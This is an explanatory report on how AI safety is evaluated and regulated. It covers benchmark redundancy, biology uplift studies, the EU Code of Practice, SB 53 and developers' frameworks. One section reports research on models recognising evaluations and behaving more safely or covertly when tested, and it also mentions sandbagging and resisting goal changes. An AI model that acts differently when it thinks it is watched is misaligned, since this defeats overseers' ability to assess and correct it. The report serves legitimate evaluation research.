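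### Safety benchmarks with the same label

Some benchmarks that developers present as safety tests are near-duplicates of capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that models' general capability had a correlation of 0.79 with scores on MT-Bench and 0.62 with scores on Chatbot Arena, two common tests of whether people or automated judges prefer a model's answers. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another about as strongly. A company could therefore train a larger model, see these scores rise and announce progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

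More recent work also finds the opposite problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and grouped them by what their creators said they measured. They analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after removing those where models' scores differed little or where there were problems with answer formats. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", were often as closely correlated as those with the same label. But safety benchmarks with the same label were often only weakly correlated, and the correlations between some pairs labelled "refusal" or "bias" were close to zero or negative.

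In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. When the score is the share of correct answers, BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A developer that used this score alongside a reasoning test could think it had tested for both bias and reasoning when it had mostly tested reasoning.

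How a benchmark is scored can also matter more than its subject. When Desai and colleagues considered both together, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). Tests that use a language model to judge free-form answers formed their own group. This resembles two arguments that depend on the same automated grader, although a shared format can affect the models' answers as well as the scoring.

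*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, InjecAgent tests whether it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task it completes. The median correlation between the scores was only 0.22.

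A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The AgentHarm score counts how much of the task the agent completes and ignores whether it refuses, so a model can look safe partly because it isn't capable enough to finish. R-Judge's main score has a different weakness. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark combines these two figures into

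2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which is better than five of the 21 models with valid results.

A low correlation can be misleading when it comes from only a few models. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They found a strong correlation between AgentHarm and a test of whether models answer disguised forbidden requests (0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they are better candidates for near-duplicates, although the uncertainty interval for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

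A large number of safety benchmarks may also contain few distinct methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys 210 of them, each coded by hand. After the first 160, further batches added no substantively new patterns. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only measure was the share of answers that passed or failed, and 66% did not state which risks they were meant to reveal. Without that statement, a developer cannot easily tell whether a benchmark fills a gap. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) groups benchmark questions by meaning to find subjects that are crowded or empty. This requires no scores, but it is only a partial remedy because two questions about the same subject can still test different things.

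### What a high correlation shows

A high correlation between two tests lets a developer use one to predict roughly how the other would rank a group of models. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) treats two benchmarks as substitutes when their correlation exceeds 0.8. Of 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with physical space, two pairs met this condition, with correlations of 0.876 and 0.860. Someone choosing a model for a robot could reasonably save money by running only one benchmark from each pair.

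A release decision is different because it concerns one model. Suppose a developer has ten models and gives each a general coding test and an intrusion test. The tests put nine of the models in the same order, but the newest model is fifth at coding and first at intrusion. Its ranks differ by four, and the four models it overtakes each move by one. Spearman's formula, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, gives

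1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 20 / 990 ≈ 0.88.

A developer that dropped the intrusion test as redundant would lose the only sign that its new model is unusually dangerous. The correlation is high because the other nine models behave as expected, but the developer has to decide about the new one.

Including old models can also inflate the correlation. Suppose two tests rank nine models, three from each of three generations. Both tests rank every newer model above every older one, but they put the models within each generation in opposite orders. The squared differences in rank add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 24 / 720 = 0.8, despite the complete disagreement within each generation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns about this effect. One of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart will rank similarly on almost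 anything. Some pairs of benchmarks in the analysis also have as few as five models in common.

Correlation across models also doesn't show whether two tests have the same blind spots. In Littlewood and colleagues' model, the benefit of a second technique depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the first, so the techniques have to be compared across hazards rather than across models. A biology benchmark and a cybersecurity benchmark could rank models identically, because both scores rise with general ability, and still cover different dangers. Conversely, two benchmarks with uncorrelated scores could both fail to test for the risk that the model is stolen.

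### Biology questions and a biology laboratory

In 2026, two studies used different kinds of test to find out whether language models help novices with biology that people could misuse. Both gave participants leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested participants with questions and computer-based problems. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, either with language models or with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked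 alone, without written procedures, on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Result | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on difficult virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Completed the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

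On the virology questions, novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet, who scored 22.2%. Across all the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. But this is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. In the laboratory, however, only four people with language models and five without them finished the core sequence.

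The models may still have helped in the laboratory trial. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected much higher rates than occurred. The participants with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect or a substantial one, but an increase as large as the one in the question study is unlikely for these novices and tasks.

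Several things could explain the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Some of the work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. In the question study, the models' advantage disappeared on a virology design task for which everyone received the key research paper. That result is less reliable, however, because the task instructions contained errors and some models refused to help.

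The question study shows that the models contained knowledge most novices lack, and that novices could use some of it to write better answers, though only ten people answered the written questions. It can't show whether anyone could carry out the work. The trial measured practical work directly, but only for novices with limited training in using AI, on separate tasks with the equipment already in place. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or the more capable models that developers have released since. Both studies may also understate what a skilled user could get from the same models. In the question study, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

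The two kinds of test are therefore not near-duplicates, even though both concern biological misuse and compare people with and without AI. A developer who saw only the question results might assume that novices had become capable of dangerous laboratory work. A developer who saw only the trial's main result might conclude that the models gave no help, but the trial was too small to show that.

### When a model recognises a test

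Benchmarks and red teaming both rely on a model behaving in tests as it would with real users. This assumption fails if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. It measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. The scores are only approximate, because the real interactions came from public sources and may differ from those a developer sees.

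A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether recognition affects behaviour is mixed. OpenAI says that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's written reasoning about being in a test. This changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most small effects on the answers of models with publicly available weights in another. The size of the effect may therefore depend on the model and the behaviour being tested.

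A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation. It also describes training that reduced covert behaviour in OpenAI's models but made them more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

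More tests of the same kind do not correct an error that they all share. Suppose a model would give harmful help in 10% of conversations with skilled attackers, but it recognises 80% of tests and always refuses when it does. Testers will see harmful help in only 0.2 × 10% = 2% of their attempts. Adding five benchmarks that the model recognises equally often will make their estimate more precise, but it will still be about 2%. In Claveau's terms, the tests are systematically biased.

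Li and colleagues note that recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may believe that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognition is probably less of a problem in trials with human users, because the participants have real tasks and ask for help in their own words, but none of these studies measured this.

### Evidence from internals and real use

Studies of a model's internals can reduce the problem because researchers don't have to ask the model whether it recognises a test. Li and colleagues describe work that detected recognition from the internal activity of a model with public weights, and other work in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered that activity. If a model refuses harmful requests less often after researchers suppress the signs of recognition, its original test results were probably too favourable.

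*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes an experiment that checked this approach on a known difference. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity and got it to behave as it did with real users. The approach can therefore work when people have created the difference deliberately, but a difference that arises during ordinary training may be harder to find. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that the size and even the direction of such adjustments' effects have varied across models.

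Evidence from a model's internals is only partly independent of the behavioural tests, because researchers have to give the model some task while they study it. If nobody has written a task about hospitals' software suppliers, looking inside the model during the existing tasks will not fill the gap. Outside evaluators usually can't do this work on the leading commercial models, because developers rarely give them the access it requires.

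A developer can simulate deployment by taking past conversations with customers, removing the last answer from each and having a new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that such simulations can be much better than traditional evaluations at finding new kinds of misbehaviour and estimating how often they will occur. One reason is that a set of tests may not cover everything customers do.

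Old conversations contain traces of the model that took part in them. Li and colleagues found that the original model's family affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced as many as nine messages. Past customers also had a less capable model, so they may not have attempted tasks that only the new model can do.

Rare dangers are the main reason to keep other tests. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to attack a hospital, a sample of 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI's paper describes traditional evaluations as still crucial for stress tests and rare risks. Red teamers can simulate a thousand such attempts in a week, although the model may recognise some as tests.

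## What rules require and what developers publish

Tests of AI models leave gaps that other techniques could fill, but a developer rushing to release a model may not look for those techniques unless it has to. The EU now has a code of practice that covers risk assessment step by step and names many methods. California instead requires large developers to publish their own approach.

### Who follows the EU Code

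The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks that arise from those models' capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply.

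The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models may pass this threshold within a few years. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future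 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and repeat the assessment if the model or its use changes materially. In between, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

### What the Code asks for at each step

| Step | What the developer must do | Methods the chapter names |
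|---|---|---|
| Identification | List the systemic risks and write scenarios for each | None, but it supplies lists of risk types and sources |
| Information from outside the model | Gather information relevant to each risk | Eight, from literature reviews to expert panels |
| Model evaluations | Test what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has | Eight, from question sets to trials with users |
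| Risk modelling | Work out the paths by which harm could happen | None |
| Risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | None, but it lists formats for the result |
| Monitoring after release | Gather information about the model in use | Eleven, from user feedback to rewards for reporting flaws |

To identify risks, developers compile their own list under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to take account of serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. This is sensible, since hospitals found hazards in incident records that they had missed in workshops.

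Every signatory must also assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The hospital case would come under cyberattacks.

An appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities and ten are tendencies, such as a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. The other 13 include the number and motivation of attackers and the vulnerability of their possible targets, such as hospitals, so a developer that went through the whole list would have to consider more than its own model. The appendix describes the list as non-exhaustive, but if signatories treat it as complete, they could all overlook the same hazards.

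The eight methods for gathering information from outside the model are web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, studies of past incidents, forecasts, expert interviews or panels, and consultation with the public. A Delphi survey would count as an expert panel. In the hospital case, this step would supply the number of attackers and their chance of success without the model.

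The examples of model evaluations are question sets, task-based tests, benchmarks, red teaming, trials with users, simulations, stand-ins for tests that would use classified material, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to show a trait they want to study. Developers must also include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour.

The chapter requires testers to try as hard to get results from the model as the attackers in the scenarios would, and to give it the tools that customers are likely to give it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. For most risks and methods, the chapter describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for the work.

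The chapter defines **risk modelling** as a structured process for specifying how a risk could lead to harm. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods and build on their scenarios. The chapter does not name any method, so a fault tree, a bow tie or STPA could qualify.

Developers must estimate both the probability and severity of a risk, but they can do so in words. One of the chapter's examples is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

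A developer could use the word "likely" for very different probabilities. In the Delphi example, the median estimate of the number of attackers implied 0.72 added attacks a year, and the highest estimate implied 2.4. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one added attack in a year is 1 − *e*^(−0.72) ≈ 51% for the median and 1 − *e*^(−2.4) ≈ 91% for the highest.

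**Monitoring.** The eleven examples include anonymous reporting channels, analysis of usage records, and watching public forums and known malicious software for signs of misuse. The chapter asks for more thorough work on causes when a model contributes to a serious incident. The developer then has to produce a root cause analysis that includes which safeguards failed or were bypassed. The fishbone method was designed for this kind of analysis.

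### Whether one method would be enough

The Code requires a developer to run capability tests, gather information from other sources, model how harm could happen, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. These techniques have different functions, so a developer could not comply by running capability tests alone.

The chapter requires much less variety within each step. The methods it lists are examples, mostly joined with "and/or", so a developer could in principle choose one from each list, or several that are near-duplicates. For example, a benchmark may be a set of questions, so a developer that reports results from question sets, benchmarks and automated tasks has used three of the eight named evaluation methods, but one of them may have added little. The chapter does not instruct developers to compare what their chosen methods might miss.

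The terms "appropriate" and "state of the art" set some minimum. The chapter defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the state of the art as research, governance and technology that goes beyond it. A developer that ran only one web search and one benchmark would struggle to argue that it met this standard. But best practice depends on what a small group of companies accepts, so if none of them uses fault trees, the definition gives a newcomer no reason to start, though the chapter allows methods that go further.

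The steps also depend on one another. Developers have to use the information they gathered from outside the model to design their evaluations, and base their risk models on their scenarios. This makes the tests more relevant, but a hazard missed in one step can also be missed in the next. Suppose a developer's scenarios leave out 30 of 100 hazards. Modelling those scenarios carefully will not reveal any of the 30. If open-ended testing finds 10 of them, the other 20 will remain unknown until monitoring or an accident reveals them.

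The Code does more to vary the people involved. Test teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject, and independent outside evaluators must also test the model. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The second exemption applies only if the developer foresees no materially different scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the models would materially raise the risk. The benchmark condition alone would be weak, because a model can be unusually good at something that none of the benchmarks measures.

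### Safeguards and acceptable risk

Developers must test their safeguards under attack, and the more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. They must also consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective. In the hospital case, a filter that stops 90% of attackers in the week of release may stop fewer once people start sharing ways around it.

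Developers must use tiers to decide whether each of the four specified risks is acceptable. For some other risks, they can use different criteria instead. They must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add its tendencies, risk estimates or other measures. The developer in the hospital case could therefore set a tier at "completes most intrusion tasks without help" without including the expected number of attacks.

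The developer must still take the estimate into account when it decides. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment, and judge whether each risk separately and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. Judging the overall risk could reveal the combined effect of many small risks, which a risk matrix does not show.

### Justifying the choice of method

Developers that rely on a particular process or measure to comply with the Code have to keep a justification for it and give that justification to the European AI Office on request. They don't have to justify their set of techniques as a whole. A developer could explain well why it chose each of five tests without considering whether the fifth added anything to the other four.

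Most of the detail goes to the AI Office, not the public. Before release, a developer sends the Office a report that describes how it identified risks, the results of its risk modelling, its estimates and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which is close to the distinction between residual and inherent risk. The developer publishes only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may never see the likelihoods it estimated.

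The chapter says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions, but it does not mention ISO 31000 or IEC 31010. It also names no methods for risk modelling, so a developer could use the IEC catalogue to find some and its selection criteria to help justify the choice.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, and as less strict than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

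California requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. According to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" several things, starting with "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could cite ISO 31000 and IEC 31010 here, since both are international standards. But the clause doesn't name any particular standard, and the developer only has to describe its approach. For example, it might write that it reviews relevant standards every year and adopts those it finds useful.

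Even so, this wording could have some effect, because the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer whose framework says it uses IEC 31010 to help choose techniques would have to do so. That obligation may also make lawyers reluctant to mention the standard.

The framework must also address catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. This matters because the models in the misconfigured tests of 2026 did damage outside the company with no customer involved.

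Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows developers to remove passages from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security and secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. If a published framework has no estimate of likelihood and no note about a removed passage, the framework probably never included one, though the developer may have an estimate in another document.

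A developer that follows the EU Code has to carry out several kinds of analysis, but the public may see little of the result. Under SB 53, the public gets a document to read, although the standards clause lets the developer choose its techniques.

### What company frameworks said before the new rules

Developers had published safety frameworks before either set of rules applied. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five of them as they stood in early 2025. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI that surpasses humans, but it presents only the writers' own views. The table draws on the review and the passages it quotes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so the table shows their earlier policies.

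| Function | Anthropic, March 2025 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | The most likely and consequential threats, with a case that no others pose substantial risk | Catastrophic scenarios that the company could reasonably envision | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Why could it happen? | Actors, routes of attack and the capabilities they lack | The smallest set of "tripwires" that any such scenario requires | The smallest set of capabilities that the paths require |
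| How likely is it? | No process for estimating probabilities published | No process for estimating probabilities published | No process for estimating probabilities published |
| How well do safeguards work? | Standards for deployment and security that become stricter as capabilities grow | Tests on a model tailored to the danger, to judge the risk before safeguards | A safety case for each dangerous capability level the model reaches |
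| Is the risk acceptable? | Pause development if the company cannot meet the required standard; no acceptable residual risk published | No acceptable residual risk published | Release only if a governance body finds the safety case adequate; no acceptable residual risk published |

The three companies answered the first two questions in much the same way. Each started from a severe harm and worked backwards to the capabilities a model would need. The reasoning resembles a fault tree, but it mostly stops at the model and covers customers, staff and other organisations in less detail. A developer would probably gain little by borrowing another company's list of capabilities, since the lists came from similar reasoning.

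Anthropic also said it would map the "most likely" threats. To pick these out, staff must have judged how likely different threats were, but the policy did not include a process for turning those judgements into probabilities.

Developers also publish relevant work outside their frameworks. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI published a hazard analysis of models that write code, such as the company's Codex. They looked for technical, social, political and economic hazards, drawing partly on tests of how well the models could follow complex instructions. The analysis was an early application of a general safety engineering technique to a language model. OpenAI's later work on simulated deployment estimates likelihood, in the form of how often a new model will misbehave, although misbehaviour in a conversation is several steps away from harm to a patient.

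### The criticism of capability thresholds

Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that companies list known dangers and guard against them without estimating the total risk. They would have each company answer four questions:

- What is the chance that nobody anticipated a dangerous capability?
- What is the chance that tests fail to detect one?
- What is the chance that the company cannot provide adequate safeguards?
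- How much risk remains after all the safeguards?

The first two questions concern blind spots. An invented example shows why a result below a threshold does not settle them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can carry out intrusions without help. Its test misses 20% of models with this ability and never flags a model without it. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

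(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

Suppose there is also an independent 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that nobody designed a test for. The chance that it has at least one of the two dangerous abilities is then 1 − 0.92 × 0.95, or about 13%. More careful intrusion tests would reduce the 8% but not the 5%. To reduce the 5%, the developer needs a technique for finding new dangers.

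Collman and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding words to the companies' sentences. Where Google DeepMind wrote about safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose", because the company can act only on its test results. They also point out that tests set a lower limit on what a model can do, since someone may later find a way to make it do more.

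Collman and colleagues' strongest example is persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. They reply that good evidence that the risk is below some percentage would justify the omission, but a lack of understanding does not. The EU Code has since resolved part of this complaint. Harmful manipulation is one of its four specified risks, so Anthropic and the other signatories now have to assess it.

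For comparison, the critics describe how oil companies separate known risks, which they have documented and either accepted or planned for, from unexpected ones. When these companies investigate an accident or near miss, they aim partly to move risks from the second group to the first. The critics also say that NASA often publishes estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure, along with thresholds at which it would stop.

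The critics also suggest that companies avoid such numbers because honest ones would be alarming. This part of their argument is weaker because it concerns motives, which the frameworks do not reveal, and because it follows from their belief that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. Readers who reject that belief can still accept that a framework should include a way to estimate what it might have missed.

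Ziosi and colleagues reach a milder version of the same conclusion. They find that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. One reason they give is that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and deal with systems built for narrow tasks. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code.

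### The case for capability thresholds

Developers can reply that likelihoods are too uncertain to guide a decision, and that testing the model gives earlier and firmer evidence. Koessler and Schuett also considered the likelihood of an AI catastrophe very hard to estimate. A developer can test a model's hacking skill during training and repeat the test the next day, but can only collect records of misuse after it has happened.

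The formula for the hospital case supports part of this reply. If the model gives attackers no help, it adds no successful attacks, no matter how many attackers there are or how weak the safeguards are. The developer would not need to resolve the disagreement among the experts in the Delphi survey. A reliable finding that a model lacks a necessary capability can replace several estimates that nobody can make well.

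The argument no longer works once the model helps attackers. With the earlier figures for the model's help and the safeguards, the experts' final estimates of 180 to 800 attackers give 0.54 to 2.4 added attacks a year. The developer then has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and the capability test does not measure how many people will try to get past them. Thresholds are most useful for deciding when a developer needs to do more analysis, and least useful for deciding whether to release a model that has crossed one.

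Tests also do not always give firmer evidence. Models can recognise some tests, and the two biology studies differed widely on how much the same generation of models helped novices.

A developer that is uncertain about likelihood has good reason not to publish a single number, but less reason to publish no estimate at all, because a range would show how uncertain it is. Critics would dispute the range, which Collman and colleagues consider a large part of the reason to publish one. In the hospital case, publishing "between 0.54 and 2.4 added attacks a year" would let outside experts see that the result depends mainly on the number of attackers, and some of those experts may have better records of past attacks than the developer does.

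## How to assemble a set and when to stop

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 specifies how many techniques a developer should use, so each developer needs its own reasons for adding another and its own rule for when to stop.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for using several techniques depends on four premises:

1. Every technique misses some hazards or leaves some questions unanswered.
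2. Different techniques miss different things.
3. What another technique adds is worth its cost.
4. The developer can combine the results well enough to make a better decision.

The evidence for the first premise is good, since even experienced hospital teams missed failures that their own staff had reported. The evidence for the second is weaker. In theory, using a different technique is better than repeating the same one when the two are equally good, but most of the workshop studies could not separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the people. Where the second premise is false, the developer would do just as well repeating the technique it already uses.

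The other two premises, that the developer can reconcile the results and that the results influence its decisions, are easier to overlook. If either is false, a developer could run ten techniques with different blind spots and still waste its time. Koessler and Schuett say that companies need structures and processes to ensure that risk assessments influence decisions. Without them, even good techniques won't affect what the developer does.

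### Ten hazards and five techniques

Suppose the hospital developer faces ten hazards and can choose among five techniques. Effort is measured in weeks of its security team's time, and all the figures are invented.

| Technique | Hazards it finds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark suite A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Benchmark suite A2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 |
| Red teaming | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| Bow tie | 6, 7 | 1 |
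| STPA | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |

In seven weeks, the developer could run both benchmark suites and the red teaming, and find six hazards. In the same time, it could instead run suite A and STPA and find eight. The three techniques find fewer because they all find hazards 2 and 3, and none finds 7, 8 or 9.

A natural shortcut is to keep picking the technique that finds the most new hazards per week. Suite A, suite A2 and the bow tie all start at two per week. If the developer picks suite A first, the bow tie still finds two new hazards in one week, so it comes next. Suite A2 comes third because it adds hazard 5 at 0.5 hazards per week, while STPA would add hazards 8 and 9 at 0.4 per week. These three techniques find seven hazards in five weeks, and no other technique fits in the two weeks left.

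Mathematicians call this the maximum coverage problem: choose sets within a budget so that together they contain as many items as possible. It has diminishing returns, because a technique never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. The bow tie adds two hazards to suite A, but nothing to suite A and STPA together. The best choice for each budget shows the same pattern:

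| Weeks available | Best set | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suite A | 4 |
| 3 | Suite A, bow tie | 6 |
| 5 | Suite A, bow tie, suite A2 | 7 |
| 7 | Suite A, STPA | 8 |
| 9 | Suite A, suite A2, STPA | 9 |

The developer finds six hazards in the first three weeks and only three more in the next six. The best set of techniques for a longer assessment may leave out some that belong in the best set for a shorter one. Bow tie analysis is worth including if the developer has three weeks but is a waste of time if it has seven, so the developer should decide how many weeks to spend before it starts.

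If all techniques take the same amount of time, a developer who always picks the one that adds the most new hazards is guaranteed to find at least 63% of the hazards that the best set would find. The guarantee does not hold if the techniques take different amounts of time and the developer picks by new hazards per week. But there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of five techniques, so the developer can check them all.

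In practice, hazards differ in severity. If hazard 9 is an attack on every hospital in a region, STPA alone may be a better use of five weeks than the three techniques that find seven other hazards. The developer also doesn't know in advance which hazards each technique will find, but it can make a rough version of the table from records of earlier assessments, or by testing each technique on an old system whose failures it already knows.

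None of the five techniques in the table finds hazard 10. Using all of them would take 13 weeks, and the developer would find nine hazards with no way of knowing that there was a tenth. A larger budget only helps if the developer spends some of it on sources not in the table, such as incident records or people who have never worked with its security team.

### When another result is worth paying for

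Finding a hazard helps only if it changes what the developer does. The value of information accounts for this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally.

Suppose the developer is choosing between an open release and a release to vetted customers only. It thinks there is an 80% chance that its safeguards stop 90% of attackers, in which case an open release adds 0.6 successful attacks a year. Otherwise they stop only half, and it adds 3. To keep the sums short, assume the restricted release adds none, but the developer considers the lost benefits as bad as 1.5 attacks. The expected loss from an open release is

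0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.08,

which is less than 1.5, so without further evidence the developer would release the model openly.

Suppose a red-teaming exercise exposes weak safeguards 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. There is a 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% chance that it changes the decision, and each time it does, the developer accepts a loss of 1.5 instead of 3. The exercise therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.14 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.21 attacks a year.

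| Next step | Value in attacks a year |
|---|---|
| One red-teaming exercise | 0.21 |
| A second exercise that has a separate 70% chance of exposing weak safeguards | 0.06 more |
| A second exercise that misses exactly what the first one missed | 0 more |
| Any exercise, if restricting the release were as bad as 4 attacks | 0 |

In the last row, the developer would release the model openly whatever the red team found. The results might still change how the developer repairs the safeguards, but only if someone has time to make the repairs.

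*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) uses a simple model to show that a finding has no value exactly when the best repair would be the same whatever the finding. Zhang and Esposito also studied a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews. Its reviewers produced new findings about once a fortnight, but the company made only three significant changes to the live system in five months, and no record of a code change cites a finding. They cautiously suggest that repairs were scarcer than information, although the company may have saved up changes to release together. A developer short of repairs would gain more from adding an engineer than from adding another test.

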